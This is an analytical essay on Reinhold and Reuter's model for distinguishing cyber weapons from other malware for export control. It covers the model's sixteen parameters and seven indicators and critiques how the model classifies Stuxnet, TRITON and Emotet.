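# Reinhold and Reuter's model for telling cyber weapons from other malicious software

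## Why arms control needs to recognise a cyber weapon before it is used

In 2021 Thomas Reinhold and Christian Reuter, computer scientists at the Technical University of Darmstadt, published *Towards a Cyber Weapons Assessment Model*, a method for deciding from the technical features of malicious software whether it is a weapon. Reuter heads the Darmstadt research group on Science and Technology for Peace and Security. Reinhold was his doctoral student and has also worked at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF) since 2023, according to PRIF's *Dr Thomas Reinhold*. They wrote the method for arms control, especially for export licensing offices, which must decide before anyone has used the software. States have not agreed on a binding definition of a cyber weapon, and even the term is controversial because of what it implies in the law of war.

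### Malware and its parts

Malware is software made to harm, spy on or take over computer systems against their owners' will. It usually depends on a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. The flaw may be an ordinary design choice. Herr and Rosenzweig (2015), in *Cyber Weapons and Export Control*, give the example of the Love Letter virus of 2000. Windows hid the file endings it recognised, so a program whose name ended in ".TXT.vbs" looked like a text file. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the product's maker does not yet know about and so has no fix for. Exploits are bought and sold, and Herr and Rosenzweig cite prices in the hundreds of thousands of dollars.

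Propagation is how malware spreads from one system to another, for example by mass email or on a USB stick carried to a machine with no network connection. The payload is the part that produces the intended effect, such as copying passwords, deleting files or changing the speed of a motor. Many operators also continue to direct their malware after release. The servers and channels they use for this are called command and control, a military term.

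Many of the tools used in cyberattacks are dual use, meaning that they serve both civilian and military ends. A security firm testing a client's network with permission runs the same exploits as an attacker, to find vulnerabilities before the attacker does. An inspector cannot tell from the exploit alone which of the two will run it.

### Why the verdict cannot wait for the damage

Export control legally requires sellers to obtain a state licence before selling listed goods abroad. The manufacturer submits technical details, and the authority compares them with thresholds that states have negotiated and written into national law. A treaty that capped stockpiles would need similar thresholds, and so would verification, which checks whether the parties are complying. In each case, the decision has to be made before the tool is used. Herr and Rosenzweig argued six years before the Darmstadt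 paper that nobody can decide whether to make, sell or stockpile a tool using a definition that can only be applied after the tool has been used.

A government that wants to know whether it has just suffered an armed attack has a different problem from a licensing officer, because it can already examine the damage and may have a suspect. Most of the definitions that Reinhold and Reuter review are better suited to the government's problem.

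### Intent, effect and context

In *Cyber-Weapons*, Rid and McBurney (2012) define a cyber weapon by its aim, as code that is used, or designed to be used, to threaten or cause physical, functional or mental harm to structures, systems or living beings. They also draw a technical distinction, arguing that ready-made tools cause embarrassment and inconvenience, while truly destructive attacks require bespoke and highly complex packages. The Register (2012) reported that Rid also distinguished code that itself damages a system from a denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic that does only "second order" damage. Reinhold and Reuter therefore go too far when they say that this approach dispenses with technical considerations altogether. But the definition still depends on the aim, which an examiner who has the program but not the attacker can only infer or guess.

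Brown and Tullos rejected intent as a criterion on practical grounds. In their Small Wars Journal article *On the Spectrum of Cyberspace Operations* (2012), they pointed out that the victim state would have to work out its adversary's motive while events unfolded in milliseconds, and might well treat a spying operation as an attack if the effects looked like one. They therefore arranged operations along a spectrum of effects. Access is at one end, and includes the flash-drive infection that let unknown intruders into a classified US military network in 2008. Disruption, in the middle, interrupts the flow of information or the working of a system without physical damage. One of their examples is Operation Cupcake of 2010, in which the British government replaced the bomb-making instructions in an al-Qaeda magazine with cupcake recipes. Attacks are at the other end, and their foreseeable results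 include damage to property, injury or death.

Brown and Tullos's spectrum classifies operations, but Reinhold and Reuter use it to classify software, counting only the software behind destructive attacks as a cyber weapon. This is awkward because the code that gains access to a system is the same whether the operator then copies files or wrecks a turbine. Brown and Tullos themselves advised analysing access separately from whatever follows it.

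The most influential definition comes from the Tallinn Manual, which independent experts wrote for NATO's cyber defence centre and which Reinhold and Reuter call a quasi-official point of reference. It covers means of warfare that "by design, use, or intended use" can injure or kill people, or damage or destroy objects. This definition can apply to a program before it is used, because an unused program already has a design and either has or lacks the capability to cause such harm, although Herr and Rosenzweig class it as a definition by effects that works only after the event. However, it gives no procedure for finding out what a given program can do. Reinhold and Reuter evidently value the part about capability, since they use it as their criterion for judging real malware and drop the words about design, use and intended use.

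Other writers take a strategic view. Mele's *Cyber-weapons* starts from Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and turned a theoretical debate into a practical one. Mele argues that a weapon can be an abstract concept, identified by the damage the attacker intends, the sensitivity of the target, and the context and purpose of the operation. Dewar, whom Reinhold and Reuter quote at some length, observes that all weapons are tools but not all tools are weapons, and concludes that analysts should study the incident and the attacker's presumed motives. Orye and Maennel also include effects on the mind, such as confusion and lost trust. These approaches don't help an office that must rule on a product that hasn't been used in an incident. But Dewar also raises a difficulty for any purely technical test, which is that in many incidents the attackers preferred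 to get in by deceiving people rather than by using a digital tool.

Sommer and Brown compare cyber tools with conventional arms. They define a weapon as a directed force whose user can control its release, forecast its effects reasonably well, and avoid harming himself, his friends or innocent third parties. A worm that nobody can steer would fail this test even if it were deadly. They also ask how much inside knowledge of the target the tool requires, how soon a defender could detect and counter it, and whether anyone could identify the perpetrator. Several of these questions concern the tool more than the attacker's state of mind, and similar ones appear in Reinhold and Reuter's model. Hatch makes the same comparison but requires mass casualties at a single time and place, as from a nuclear meltdown or an opened dam, which is a much stricter standard that Stuxnet would not meet.

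### Herr's PrEP framework

In *PrEP* (2014), Trey Herr, a political scientist then at George Washington University, defines a cyber weapon as software that combines a propagation method, one or more exploits, and a payload designed to create destructive physical or digital effects. The name PrEP abbreviates these three parts.

Dividing malware into a propagation method, an exploit and a payload matters because programmers write the exploit to fit a target and the payload to produce an effect. They can therefore reuse an exploit easily in other malware, but repurposing a payload takes more work. Propagation methods vary in scale, the number of machines they can reach, and in specificity, the share of those machines that interests the attacker. All malware has these three components, but only a destructive payload makes it a weapon. Herr and Rosenzweig count deleting data as destruction, even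 if the owner later restores everything from a backup. They exclude espionage tools because, they argue, stealing files with software is no more the use of a weapon than stealing them on paper.

They then tried the scheme on American export law, which keeps one list for dual-use goods and another for munitions. Propagation methods fit neither list. A botnet, a network of hijacked computers, is infrastructure that criminals rent out, and building one is already illegal. Exploits belong on the dual-use list because legitimate testers need them. Destructive payloads belong on the munitions list, as does a complete package containing one, because a tester proves a weakness by getting in and gains nothing by wrecking the client's system. Software that securely wipes old disks would need an individual exception.

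Reinhold and Reuter tried their model on Metasploit, a free toolkit popular with both security testers and criminals. It contains exploits and non-destructive payloads but does not come with a way to spread. By their reasoning, it is therefore neither malware nor a cyber weapon, although its exploits might still need to be listed as dual-use.

Reinhold and Reuter credit PrEP with an important technical perspective but object that it brings back intent, which Herr had dismissed as too diffuse to judge. They argue that the test still assesses the actual impact and anticipates the attacker's aims. This objection is mostly unfair to Herr. Herr and Rosenzweig ask what a payload is *capable* of doing, which an examiner can in principle establish from code that has never left the laboratory. They insisted that a definition must work before a weapon is used, and they tested theirs on a licensing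 regime and a real product. Reinhold and Reuter mention neither trial when they discuss PrEP. A trace of intent does survive in the word "designed", because the same disk-wiping function is a commercial service or an act of sabotage depending on who wants it and why.

The rest of the complaint is more convincing. PrEP provides no way to measure a payload's capabilities and no fixed series of questions that two examiners could answer and compare. Its verdict also depends entirely on one component. A crude program that spreads at random and deletes whatever it finds would pass Herr's test for a cyber weapon, just as Stuxnet does. Anyone who considers careful targeting and control part of what makes a weapon will want criteria beyond those in PrEP.

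### Profiles of weapons and of their makers

Maathuis, Pieters and van den Berg (2016) ask more questions in *Cyber Weapons*. They define a cyber weapon as a program created or used to alter or damage a system, or a computer component within it, to achieve objectives, typically military ones, against adversaries. Like Herr, they exclude espionage tools. Their weapon has an access layer that relies on a vulnerability, a transport layer that delivers the code, and a payload. They add a ten-phase life cycle that runs from the first concept through reconnaissance, testing and attack to the weapon's removal from the target system. They also add a profile that covers purpose, sophistication, specificity of target, the knowledge required and the area affected.

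Reinhold and Reuter filled in the profile for Stuxnet, the operation that neutralised Syrian radar before the 2007 air raid on a nuclear site, and the Black Energy attack that cut power in part of Ukraine in 2015. All three came out as offensive, highly sophisticated and violent. Because all three were treated as cyber weapons from the start, the result does little to show whether the profile can tell a cyber weapon from other malicious software. The entries also rely on hindsight. Under "sophistication", the table lists which state or group experts suspect of the attack, and it rates Stuxnet's reach as global because of where infections were found.

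Reinhold and Reuter do not separately object to Maathuis and colleagues' profile, and they later borrow the idea of layers. Their general objection still applies because the profile includes disruptive or destructive intent and the selection of a relevant target.

The Darmstadt review does not cover *Milware* (2015), a more empirical attempt by Herr and Armbrust to distinguish code written by states, which they call milware, from all other malware. They compared two samples of each. The state samples were the code of Sandworm, a hacking group with links to Russia that spied on Western governments, and the code from the attack on Sony. The criminal samples were Game Over Zeus, which builds a botnet and steals banking details, and Tinba, a banking trojan of only 20 kilobytes. Herr and Armbrust took the criminal samples apart in a laboratory and watched them move through a simulated network.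 For the state samples, they had only portions of the binaries, published reports and some help from a security company.

Both criminal programs got in with the Blackhole Exploit Kit, a commercial bundle that relied mostly on vulnerabilities for which fixes already existed, whereas both state samples used zero-days with very high severity ratings. On an index of how closely an email fits its recipient, the criminal messages scored between 1 and 3 and the state ones 4 or 5. Once inside a network, the state code moved towards valuable machines, apparently under human direction, while the criminal code spread to whichever machines were nearby. State payloads did little beyond what the task required, while Game Over Zeus delivered the same payload to every victim. Herr and Armbrust used these differences to build an index with four headings: propagation to the victim, propagation within the network,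 severity of the vulnerability, and tailoring of the payload.

Four samples provide only limited evidence, and Herr and Armbrust call the work a pilot and propose a follow-up with 30 to 40 state samples and 100 to 150 others. They also knew beforehand who was thought to have written each sample, so the index describes a division based on other people's attributions. State-written malware is also not necessarily a weapon. Sandworm's campaign gathered intelligence, so its code counts as milware but not, by Herr's own definition, as a cyber weapon. The useful result for the Darmstadt project is that analysts can find evidence of targeting, choice of exploits and tailoring in the software.

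### The research gap and the question

Reinhold and Reuter conclude that most existing approaches assess the attacker's intent and the potential or actual effects of the payload. They grant that this is valuable for political agreements and norms of state behaviour. However, an estimate of intent always involves speculation and reflects the interests of whoever makes it, and in their view such approaches cannot be applied before an incident. This claim is too broad for PrEP, as its trial on the export lists shows, but it is fair to the strategic definitions. They have no better answer to the 2013 entry for "intrusion software" in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a multilateral export control agreement, than to group it with the definitions based on effects.

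After a serious incident, security companies analyse the malware and publish what it can do, which vulnerabilities it exploits, which libraries it uses and which earlier samples it resembles. An authority with legal access to the code and its documentation could have established nearly all of this before the malware was released. Reinhold and Reuter therefore ask how to distinguish cyber weapons from other malicious software by features that an examiner can determine before the software is used and without knowing the context of use.

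## The sixteen parameters and seven indicators

Reinhold and Reuter follow a malicious tool from its development to the damage it causes and pick out measurable features at each stage, much as export rules for conventional arms cover components, materials and production technology as well as finished weapons. This gives them sixteen parameters, each a question about the tool, in five groups. They also sort the same parameters under seven indicators, which an authority considers when deciding whether the tool is a cyber weapon.

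### The sixteen parameters

| Stage | Parameter | What the examiner has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Production and storage | P1 | Whether the tool has a modular, extensible design intended for long use |
| | P2 | Whether it contains malicious code tailored to a selected target and its vulnerabilities |
| | P3 | Whether the developer tested it in dedicated facilities |
| | P4 | Whether an update mechanism can combine the existing payload with current exploits |
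| | P5 | Whether the developer keeps the payload in secure storage to prevent an accidental outbreak |
| Availability | P6 | Whether it can get through upstream systems and defences to the intended target |
| | P7 | Whether an operator can plant it early, keep it hidden and run the payload later |
| | P8 | Whether the developer built it for strategic goals and plans, including future conflicts |
| Deployment | P9 | Whether a person can steer the propagation and the activation of the payload |
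| | P10 | Whether it has a kill switch or something similar |
| | P11 | Whether it can recognise unrelated systems, assess what they do and leave them alone |
| Impact | P12 | How much time a defender has to react, and with what defences |
| | P13 | Whether its reliability, accuracy and containment are assured |
| | P14 | How separate it is from any host system it needs |
| Results and damage | P15 | Whether its use could spread know-how or knowledge of vulnerabilities |
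| | P16 | How long, how widely and how precisely its effects run, including harm to bystanders and to the attacker |

Most of the work of building a cyber weapon is ordinary software engineering that civilian security firms also do. According to Reinhold and Reuter, the distinguishing features are knowledge of a particular target's weaknesses and the code that exploits them, which P2 covers. Developers who write code for one target also need something similar to that target to test it on, which is why the model includes P3.

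P1 and P4 concern reuse. Vendors eventually fix vulnerabilities, although Reinhold and Reuter cite a RAND study that put the life of such flaws at nearly seven years. With a modular tool, an operator can keep the payload and replace an exploit that no longer works. Baiardi and Sammartino similarly argue in *Cyber Weapons as Components of Weapon Systems* that an attacker's infrastructure can make up for weaknesses in a particular strain of malware by coordinating and updating a weapon's modules. Reuse also carries a risk, because investigators who find the same tool in two attacks can link them to one origin. P5 covers storage, since the owner of a payload has to hide it from rivals and keep it out of the owner's own networks.

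The availability group is based on the difficulty of reaching a well-defended target. An attacker may first have to break into less important machines, unnoticed, to gather information and get past the defences on the way (P6). Because this takes time, some military strategists recommend planting tools in important systems as a precaution. US Cyber Command has extended this idea into "persistent engagement", in which it keeps tools permanently in adversaries' networks and forces them to keep watching and adapting. P7 covers the technical ability to wait in hiding, and P8 the planning behind it.

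P9 to P11 concern control during an operation. Some tools run entirely on built-in rules after release, and others need a person to direct each step through command and control. Automatic spread is hard to predict because the code may behave differently on every machine it infects. A kill switch would limit the risk, but developers rarely include one because defenders can find it fairly easily. P11 reflects the duty to protect civilian systems in war. Merely breaking into a machine can crash it, so an attacker ought to know beforehand what the machine does. Reinhold and Reuter concede that neither built-in logic nor a human operator can determine with certainty whether a system is a legitimate military target. A "yes" on P11 therefore means only that the tool has some way to check.

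The harm a tool does also depends on the state of the target. A recent security update may stop it completely, and a defender has more options against an open attempt to disrupt a service than against a payload hidden in the system (P12). Effects may also spread from the target to systems that rely on it, and then to others through further infection or chain reactions. The attacker must guess at many of these dependencies, which is why P13 requires assurance. P14 comes from the dispute over the Chinese company Huawei's role in building 5G mobile networks. If a manufacturer hides malicious code in a cheap standard component, or wires a backdoor into a chip, an examiner can hardly separate the weapon from the legitimate product around it.

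P15 concerns what other people learn from an attack. An attacker who uses a zero-day reveals it, and others can use it until every affected system has a fix. Reinhold and Reuter's example is EternalBlue, a US National Security Agency exploit later used in the 2017 NotPetya attack, which caused losses in American industry. A year before NotPetya, Aitel's *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons* (2016) dismissed the danger of reuse, pointing out that nobody had repurposed Stuxnet's code to make a second Stuxnet. Aitel argued that cyber tools are whole systems, not just code. Both positions have some support. Attackers did reuse an exploit with serious results, but reusing an exploit is much easier than rebuilding a complete weapon with its infrastructure and knowledge of the target.

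### The kill chain and the seven indicators

| Indicator | Range | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| I1: Means of propagation | From targeted and tailored to randomly spreading | P6, P8, P10 |
| I2: Autonomy of deployment and application | From human control and reconfiguration to built-in rules | P7, P8, P9, P10, P14 |
| I3: Controllability and intervention | From a payload that a person triggers and can stop to "fire and forget" | P3, P5, P9, P13 |
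| I4: Required infrastructure | Amount of support, such as command and control, communication channels and places to deposit stolen data | P1, P7, P8, P14 |
| I5: Quality of penetration | How unusual the exploits and vulnerabilities are, and how widespread | P1, P2, P4, P12 |
| I6: Direct payload effect | Type and degree of the greatest impact the developer intentionally programmed | P2, P4, P6, P12, P16 |
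| I7: Unintended effects | Testing during development, and the likelihood and handling of unexpected situations | P3, P5, P9, P10, P11, P13, P15, P16 |

Reinhold and Reuter say that the order of the indicators follows the cyber kill chain, a model of an attack as a sequence of steps. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted it at the arms company Lockheed Martin from the targeting doctrine of the US military. Their attacker works through seven steps:

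1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects a target.
2. Weaponization: the attacker combines an exploit with a remote-access program, often inside a document.
3. Delivery: the attacker sends the result to the target, for example by email, through a website or on a USB stick.
4. Exploitation: the code runs, through a vulnerability or because a user has been tricked.
5. Installation: a backdoor gives the attacker lasting access.
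6. Command and control: the infected machine contacts a server that the attacker controls.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker steals data, damages it or moves on to other machines.

Hutchins and his colleagues wrote for defenders, who can stop an intrusion by breaking the chain at any step. The indicators follow the chain's order only loosely. I1 roughly corresponds to delivery, I4 to command and control, and I6 to actions on objectives. However, I5 is about exploitation, which comes before command and control in the chain, and I7 has no corresponding step. Reconnaissance has no indicator of its own, although an examiner may find its results in code that contains details of the target. These differences don't change the verdict, because an examiner can assess the indicators in any order.

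The features that earlier definitions treated as separate parts of malware are spread across several parameters and indicators. Targeting appears in P2, P6 and P11, and so affects I1, I5, I6 and I7. Propagation has its own indicator, I1, but I2 covers who directs it. The payload's effect falls under I6 and its triggering under I3. Reusability depends mainly on P1 and P4, which affect I4, I5 and I6.

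The sixteen parameters give a fuller description than a propagation method, an exploit and a payload. Aitel had complained about an even simpler scheme, in a draft by Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin, that divided a weapon into penetration and payload. He listed other elements practitioners would expect, including persistence, movement within the network, command and control, and resistance to discovery. The Darmstadt parameters cover most of his list.

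### From the documents to a decision

The examiner goes through the indicators one at a time, using the applicant's documentation, source code samples or compiled program to answer each associated parameter with "yes", "partially", "no" or "unknown". "Unknown" is included because the documents will often be incomplete. The examiner uses these answers to estimate where the tool belongs on the indicator's range. The authority then considers all seven positions, along with the number and distribution of "yes" and "partially" answers, and decides under national law whether the tool is a cyber weapon.

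Suppose a company wants to export an intrusion-testing product for security firms to use on their clients' networks. The product contains several hundred exploits for known flaws in common office and server software, and the company adds more every week. The tester enters the addresses the client has agreed to, and can use one compromised machine to reach the next. The payload opens a remote session and leaves a harmless file as proof of entry. A single command stops the whole test and removes the product's files.

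For I1, the examiner answers "yes" on P6 because the product can pass through intermediate machines to reach a chosen target. The answer on P8 is "no" because the company's plans mention only commercial testing, and the answer on P10 is "yes" because the product has a stop command. The product doesn't spread by itself and the tester chooses every target, so it falls near the targeted end of the range. A carefully aimed weapon would fall there too, because a saboteur needs precision to avoid discovery, just as a tester needs it to stay within the contract.

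For I5, the product scores "yes" on P1 for its modular design and on P4 for its weekly updates. It scores "no" on P2 because the company hasn't written any of the code for a particular target. P12 is harder to answer, but fixes exist for all the flaws, so a defender has time and means to respond. If the examiner records that as a "yes", the product meets three of the four parameters. But its exploits are neither rare nor secret, and it belongs at the ordinary end of the range.

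If a customer then orders an extra module with a zero-day for one model of turbine controller, P2 changes to "yes". P12 changes to "no", because the defender has neither a fix nor a warning. The product moves to the other end of I5 but still has three "yes" answers out of four.

### What the parameters measure

The example depends on reading "yes" on P12 as good for the defender. Reinhold and Reuter seem to read it that way, since their reason for giving TRITON a "no" is that nobody could have mitigated the harm. On most other parameters a "yes" points towards a weapon, so a reader who looks only for "yes" answers will misread P12. The wording is part of the problem, because P12 covers an amount of time and a range of defences, P14 a degree of separation, and P16 duration, spread and precision together. If a tool's effects were brief, widespread and very precise, the authority would learn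 almost nothing from the answer "partially". Separate questions with stated thresholds would work better.

P3, P5 and P8 have a different weakness because they describe the developer more than the code. An examiner may be able to infer careful testing from a program that runs without errors, but can't tell from the code whether its owner kept it in a vault. Reinhold and Reuter answer "unknown" on P5 for both of the tools they classify as weapons. They would reply that a licensing office doesn't have to infer anything, because the law lets it demand the developer's documents. That is a fair answer when the exporter cooperates, but it doesn't help anyone who has only the code.

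P8 is harder to defend. Reinhold and Reuter set out to avoid speculation about intent, but this parameter depends on whether the developer built the tool for strategic goals and future conflicts. Planning documents would at least be better evidence than guesses about an unknown attacker. But a company that sells to a government may know little about the government's plans, and a company that does know them has good reason to leave them out of the application. P7 already covers the technical ability to plant a tool and activate it later, so the model would lose little without P8.

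Several parameters also count a developer's care as evidence of a weapon. These include testing, secure storage, a kill switch, protection of unrelated systems and containment of effects. A crude program that wipes every disk it reaches would do badly on all of them, and so look less like a weapon. Reinhold and Reuter accept this consequence, and deny that Emotet is a cyber weapon partly because its code has no dedicated measures against unintended spread and effects.

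The draft by Bellovin, Landau and Lin, which Aitel quotes at length, defines a cyber weapon as a software tool that can cause destructive, damaging or degrading effects. It treats being "targetable" as a separate property, which a weapon has if an operator can direct it against designated targets and its direct effects do as little harm as possible to other systems. A tool without this property can therefore still be a weapon. Reinhold and Reuter's approach is closer to Sommer and Brown's idea of a directed force, and it makes sense for recognising tools that a military could plan around. It is less suitable for an export office worried about damage, and it gives a manufacturer a reason to leave out the kill switch.

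The parameters barely cover the severity of the damage. I6 is meant to capture the greatest impact that the developer programmed, but four of its five parameters concern tailoring, updates, reach and the defender's time. Only P16 concerns the impact itself, and Reinhold and Reuter omit it from I6 when they assess real malware. To classify that malware, they also use the Tallinn Manual's criterion of harm.

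Reinhold had arranged this differently in *Counting Cyber Weapons*, an undated set of slides marked as work in progress. He listed five indicators, covering propagation, control of deployment, autonomy of the payload, quality of penetration and prevention of unintended effects. He classified potential impact separately, by the degree of direct damage, the number of systems affected and the duration. That arrangement was clearer because a tool's sophistication could not make up for a harmless payload.

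### The missing score

Reinhold and Reuter give no rule for turning the answers into positions on the ranges, or the seven positions into a verdict. They also don't mark which end of each range points towards a weapon. For I1 it is evidently the targeted end. For I2 and I3 it appears to be the end with human control, since they treat Emotet's lack of manual steering as a sign that it is not a weapon. But Stuxnet ran largely on built-in rules, and they still call it a weapon. As Aitel observed, complex automated decisions are central to modern attack tools, partly because they help an operation stay secret. Automated tools can therefore be very precisely targeted.

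Adding up the answers under every indicator would not solve this. The seven indicators draw on the sixteen parameters 33 times in all, so P8, P9 and P10 would each count three times, but P11 and P15 only once. The doubtful question about strategic planning would have three times the weight of the question about sparing unrelated systems. Some of the assignments are also puzzling. I3 is about whether the payload can be stopped, but it does not use the answer about the kill switch in P10. "Unknown" answers are another problem, because if an authority looks mainly at "yes" and "partially", poor documentation may make an applicant's product look more harmless.

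Reinhold and Reuter reply that they meant to provide decision support for individual cases, not a score, and they say explicitly that results are not comparable from one assessment to another. They claim to offer a common procedure, with questions specific enough to give "an appropriate degree of objectivity". They also expect states to set different thresholds as long as no binding international norm exists. Two licensing offices could therefore agree on all sixteen answers and still reach opposite decisions, as they can with other goods.

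Two years later, Reinhold's doctoral thesis, *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace* (2023), reprinted the parameters and indicators unchanged and added another argument for leaving details open. Treaty negotiators settle technical measures in extreme detail and may deliberately weaken them to reach agreement, so Reinhold saw limited use in fixing every detail beforehand. This is a reasonable defence of leaving the thresholds open. It is less convincing as a defence of leaving open which way each answer counts, because negotiators can't set a threshold for P12 until they know whether a "yes" counts for or against the tool.

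Reinhold and Reuter left the design of a scoring algorithm to future research. It would give the indicators weighted numerical values so that authorities could compare tools and set cut-off points. Its designers would first have to reword the questions of degree and decide how to treat "unknown" answers. They would also have to decide whether a destructive payload is required for calling something a weapon or is only one of seven considerations.

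## Stuxnet, TRITON and Emotet under the model

Reinhold and Reuter tested their model on three well-known pieces of malware. As they expected, Stuxnet and TRITON qualified as cyber weapons and Emotet did not. Emotet is the most revealing case because they conclude that it isn't a weapon even though they accept that it can cause serious damage.

### How they ran the test

Reinhold and Reuter did not have the developers' files, so they used technical reports that security companies and US agencies published after the attacks. They say they took from the reports only what an authority could have known beforehand, ignored what the malware went on to do, and assumed nothing about the attackers' intentions.

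After applying the seven indicators, Reinhold and Reuter used a final check adapted from the Tallinn Manual, which requires a cyber weapon to "specifically contain the technical capability" to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. They don't explain how this check relates to the indicators. Judging by the results, a tool has to satisfy both, since Emotet's capacity for damage was not enough to make it a cyber weapon.

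### Stuxnet

Stuxnet attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran through its controllers, the small industrial computers that operate valves and motors. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, a report for the security company Symantec (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), described the malware's goal as reprogramming such controllers and hiding the changes from the equipment's operators. The plant's systems had no internet connection, so the malware travelled on contractors' laptops and USB sticks.

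Stuxnet had two main versions. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a paper by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues for Symantec, reports that the older version was in circulation by November 2007. The older version spread only through infected project files for the controllers' engineering software, and it closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. The industrial security specialist Ralph Langner found that it also replayed recorded sensor readings so that the control room would see normal operation. The later version instead changed the speed of the centrifuges' rotors. It could copy itself through local networks and USB sticks, and it carried several zero-days. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) recounts that a little-known Belarusian antivirus company came across the later version in 2010. Reinhold and Reuter mistakenly place the discovery at Natanz.

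Stuxnet's tailoring to its target was the main factor in the result. It contained a description of the plant's equipment and released its payload only where the controllers matched. Reinhold and Reuter also point to the zero-days, the concealment and the fact that the attackers managed to communicate with a plant cut off from the internet. The payload could wreck machinery, so Stuxnet also passed the final check.

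Reinhold and Reuter misread part of the evidence on Stuxnet. They write that it manipulated the control-room software and exploited that software's vulnerabilities. According to Langner, all the manipulation happened on the controllers, where the attackers used ordinary product features and no zero-days. The attackers used zero-days to get the malware onto Windows computers. Stuxnet should still get a "yes" for tailored code (P2), but an examiner who looked mainly for rare exploits would find the means of delivery and could miss the destructive part. The older version of Stuxnet, which Langner considers a much more complex attack, looked almost like a legitimate project file.

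It is unclear how much damage Stuxnet did. Langner thinks the attackers wanted to shorten the centrifuges' lives without causing an obvious catastrophe, and estimates that they delayed the Iranian programme by two years. But he warns that nobody outside knows how many controllers were infected, and that the problems inspectors reported in 2009 could have had another cause. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* points out that the output of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, which would have masked any effect. Up to ten percent of these centrifuges also broke each year in normal use. The uncertainty supports Reinhold and Reuter's choice of criterion, because analysts know far more about what Stuxnet's code could do than about the damage it caused.

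### TRITON

In 2017 analysts found malware in the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The security company FireEye named it TRITON, while its competitor Dragos called it TRISIS and a US government centre called it HatMan. A safety system is a set of controllers, separate from those that run the plant, that acts when conditions become dangerous. TRITON could alter or disable one such system, Schneider Electric's Triconex.

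The attackers operated TRITON by hand through fixed communication channels and probably installed it by hand too. The malware used a previously unknown vulnerability in particular versions of the Triconex software and was designed to cover its traces if something went wrong. Dragos, whose report Reinhold and Reuter quote, considered each safety system unique, so the attackers needed specific knowledge of this plant. Dragos also saw TRITON as a framework that could deliver other payloads. Under the model, this combination of tailored code and a reusable design counts strongly towards classifying TRITON as a weapon.

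TRITON gets a "yes" for steering (P9), for a kill switch (P10) and for sparing unrelated systems (P11), apparently because a person directed each step. These parameters recur under several indicators, so human control alone accounts for seven "yes" answers.

Other answers look generous. Reinhold and Reuter credit TRITON with the ability to get through upstream systems to its target (P6). But Dragos explained that an attacker could deploy it only after breaking into the plant's network by other means, and that it had no use in ordinary office systems, so the "yes" describes the intruders' abilities more than the tool's. Reinhold and Reuter also give TRITON a "yes" for reliability and containment (P13), reasoning that its operators could watch the results and prevent errors. But FireEye wrote in its report's title that the attackers had caused "operational disruption", so unless they intended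 the disruption, they did not have full control.

The final check is harder to apply to TRITON than to Stuxnet, because disabling a safety system doesn't cause physical damage by itself. The US government centre warned of physical harm if the safety system and the industrial process were degraded at the same time, and Reinhold and Reuter's table refers to drastic damage "with additional malware". They still count TRITON as capable of harm, which is reasonable because the safety system exists to prevent such accidents. But counting it this way means a tool can pass the check by making someone else's attack more dangerous.

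### Emotet

Emotet appeared in 2014 and became the basis of a criminal business. Its operators sent huge numbers of emails with infected documents or links to them. On each infected machine they could collect passwords, send more emails and install other software. They also sold other criminals access to their botnet. US authorities ranked Emotet among the most costly and destructive malware affecting state and local government. At least one infection caused computers to overheat. An international police operation led by Europol took down Emotet's infrastructure in 2021.

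Emotet gets only one "yes", for modular design (P1), because its operators could update it and add modules. Reinhold and Reuter found no zero-days and no code written for a particular system. Some campaigns targeted selected victims, including Lithuanian state institutions, but only by choosing recipients and adapting the emails. Emotet had no kill switch or other safeguard against unintended spread, although security experts stopped it for a time by exploiting a bug in it.

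Reinhold and Reuter conclude that Emotet resembles a tool for "digital vandalism" because it damages whatever is within reach. The label fits how Emotet spread, but not the business its operators ran with it.

They are also less willing to count added payloads for Emotet than for TRITON. Under direct effects, they write in their table that no actively harmful payloads are known, but their annex lists three kinds of ransomware that Emotet delivered. If TRITON's potential includes damage that needs other malware, Emotet's should too. Treating the two consistently wouldn't reverse the verdict, since they already grant that Emotet can do damage, but it would show how little that damage counted in the verdict.

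### The answers side by side

The table of results has 32 entries for each case, because most parameters recur under several indicators.

| Malware | Yes | Partially | No | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | 21 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| TRITON | 26 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Emotet | 2 | 13 | 15 | 2 |

Reinhold and Reuter don't give these totals or use them as a score. They do observe that almost all the answers for the two weapons are "yes" or "partially". Repetition exaggerates the contrast a little. Emotet's two "yes" answers are the same answer to P1, given twice.

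The answers for TRITON and Emotet stay the same wherever a parameter recurs. Four of Stuxnet's do not.

| Parameter | "Yes" under | "Partially" under |
|---|---|---|
| P7: early planting and later activation | I2 | I4 |
| P8: strategic planning | I2, I4 | I1 |
| P9: human steering | I7 | I2, I3 |
| P13: reliability and containment | I3 | I7 |

An examiner might defend the differing entries by judging each parameter in light of the indicator above it. For example, Stuxnet's operators could steer it well enough to limit accidents, but not well enough to make it a manually controlled weapon. However, Reinhold and Reuter claim the model is objective because it asks whether the software has a specific capability, and that question should have one answer. If the same team can answer it differently in two entries, licensing offices will disagree even more.

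The "yes" that Stuxnet gets all three times on P10, the kill switch, is a plainer mistake. P10 requires a way to stop the malware immediately, but notes in the same table describe Stuxnet's kill switch as faulty and say that it had no dedicated one. Raymond, Conti and colleagues (2013) explain in *A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage* that Stuxnet would not install itself after 24 June 2012. It was also meant to delete itself from USB sticks after three infections, but that function didn't work. An expiry date doesn't meet P10 because it can't stop the malware immediately. Reinhold and Reuter themselves quote Langner's finding that the attackers had no technical means of calling the attack off.

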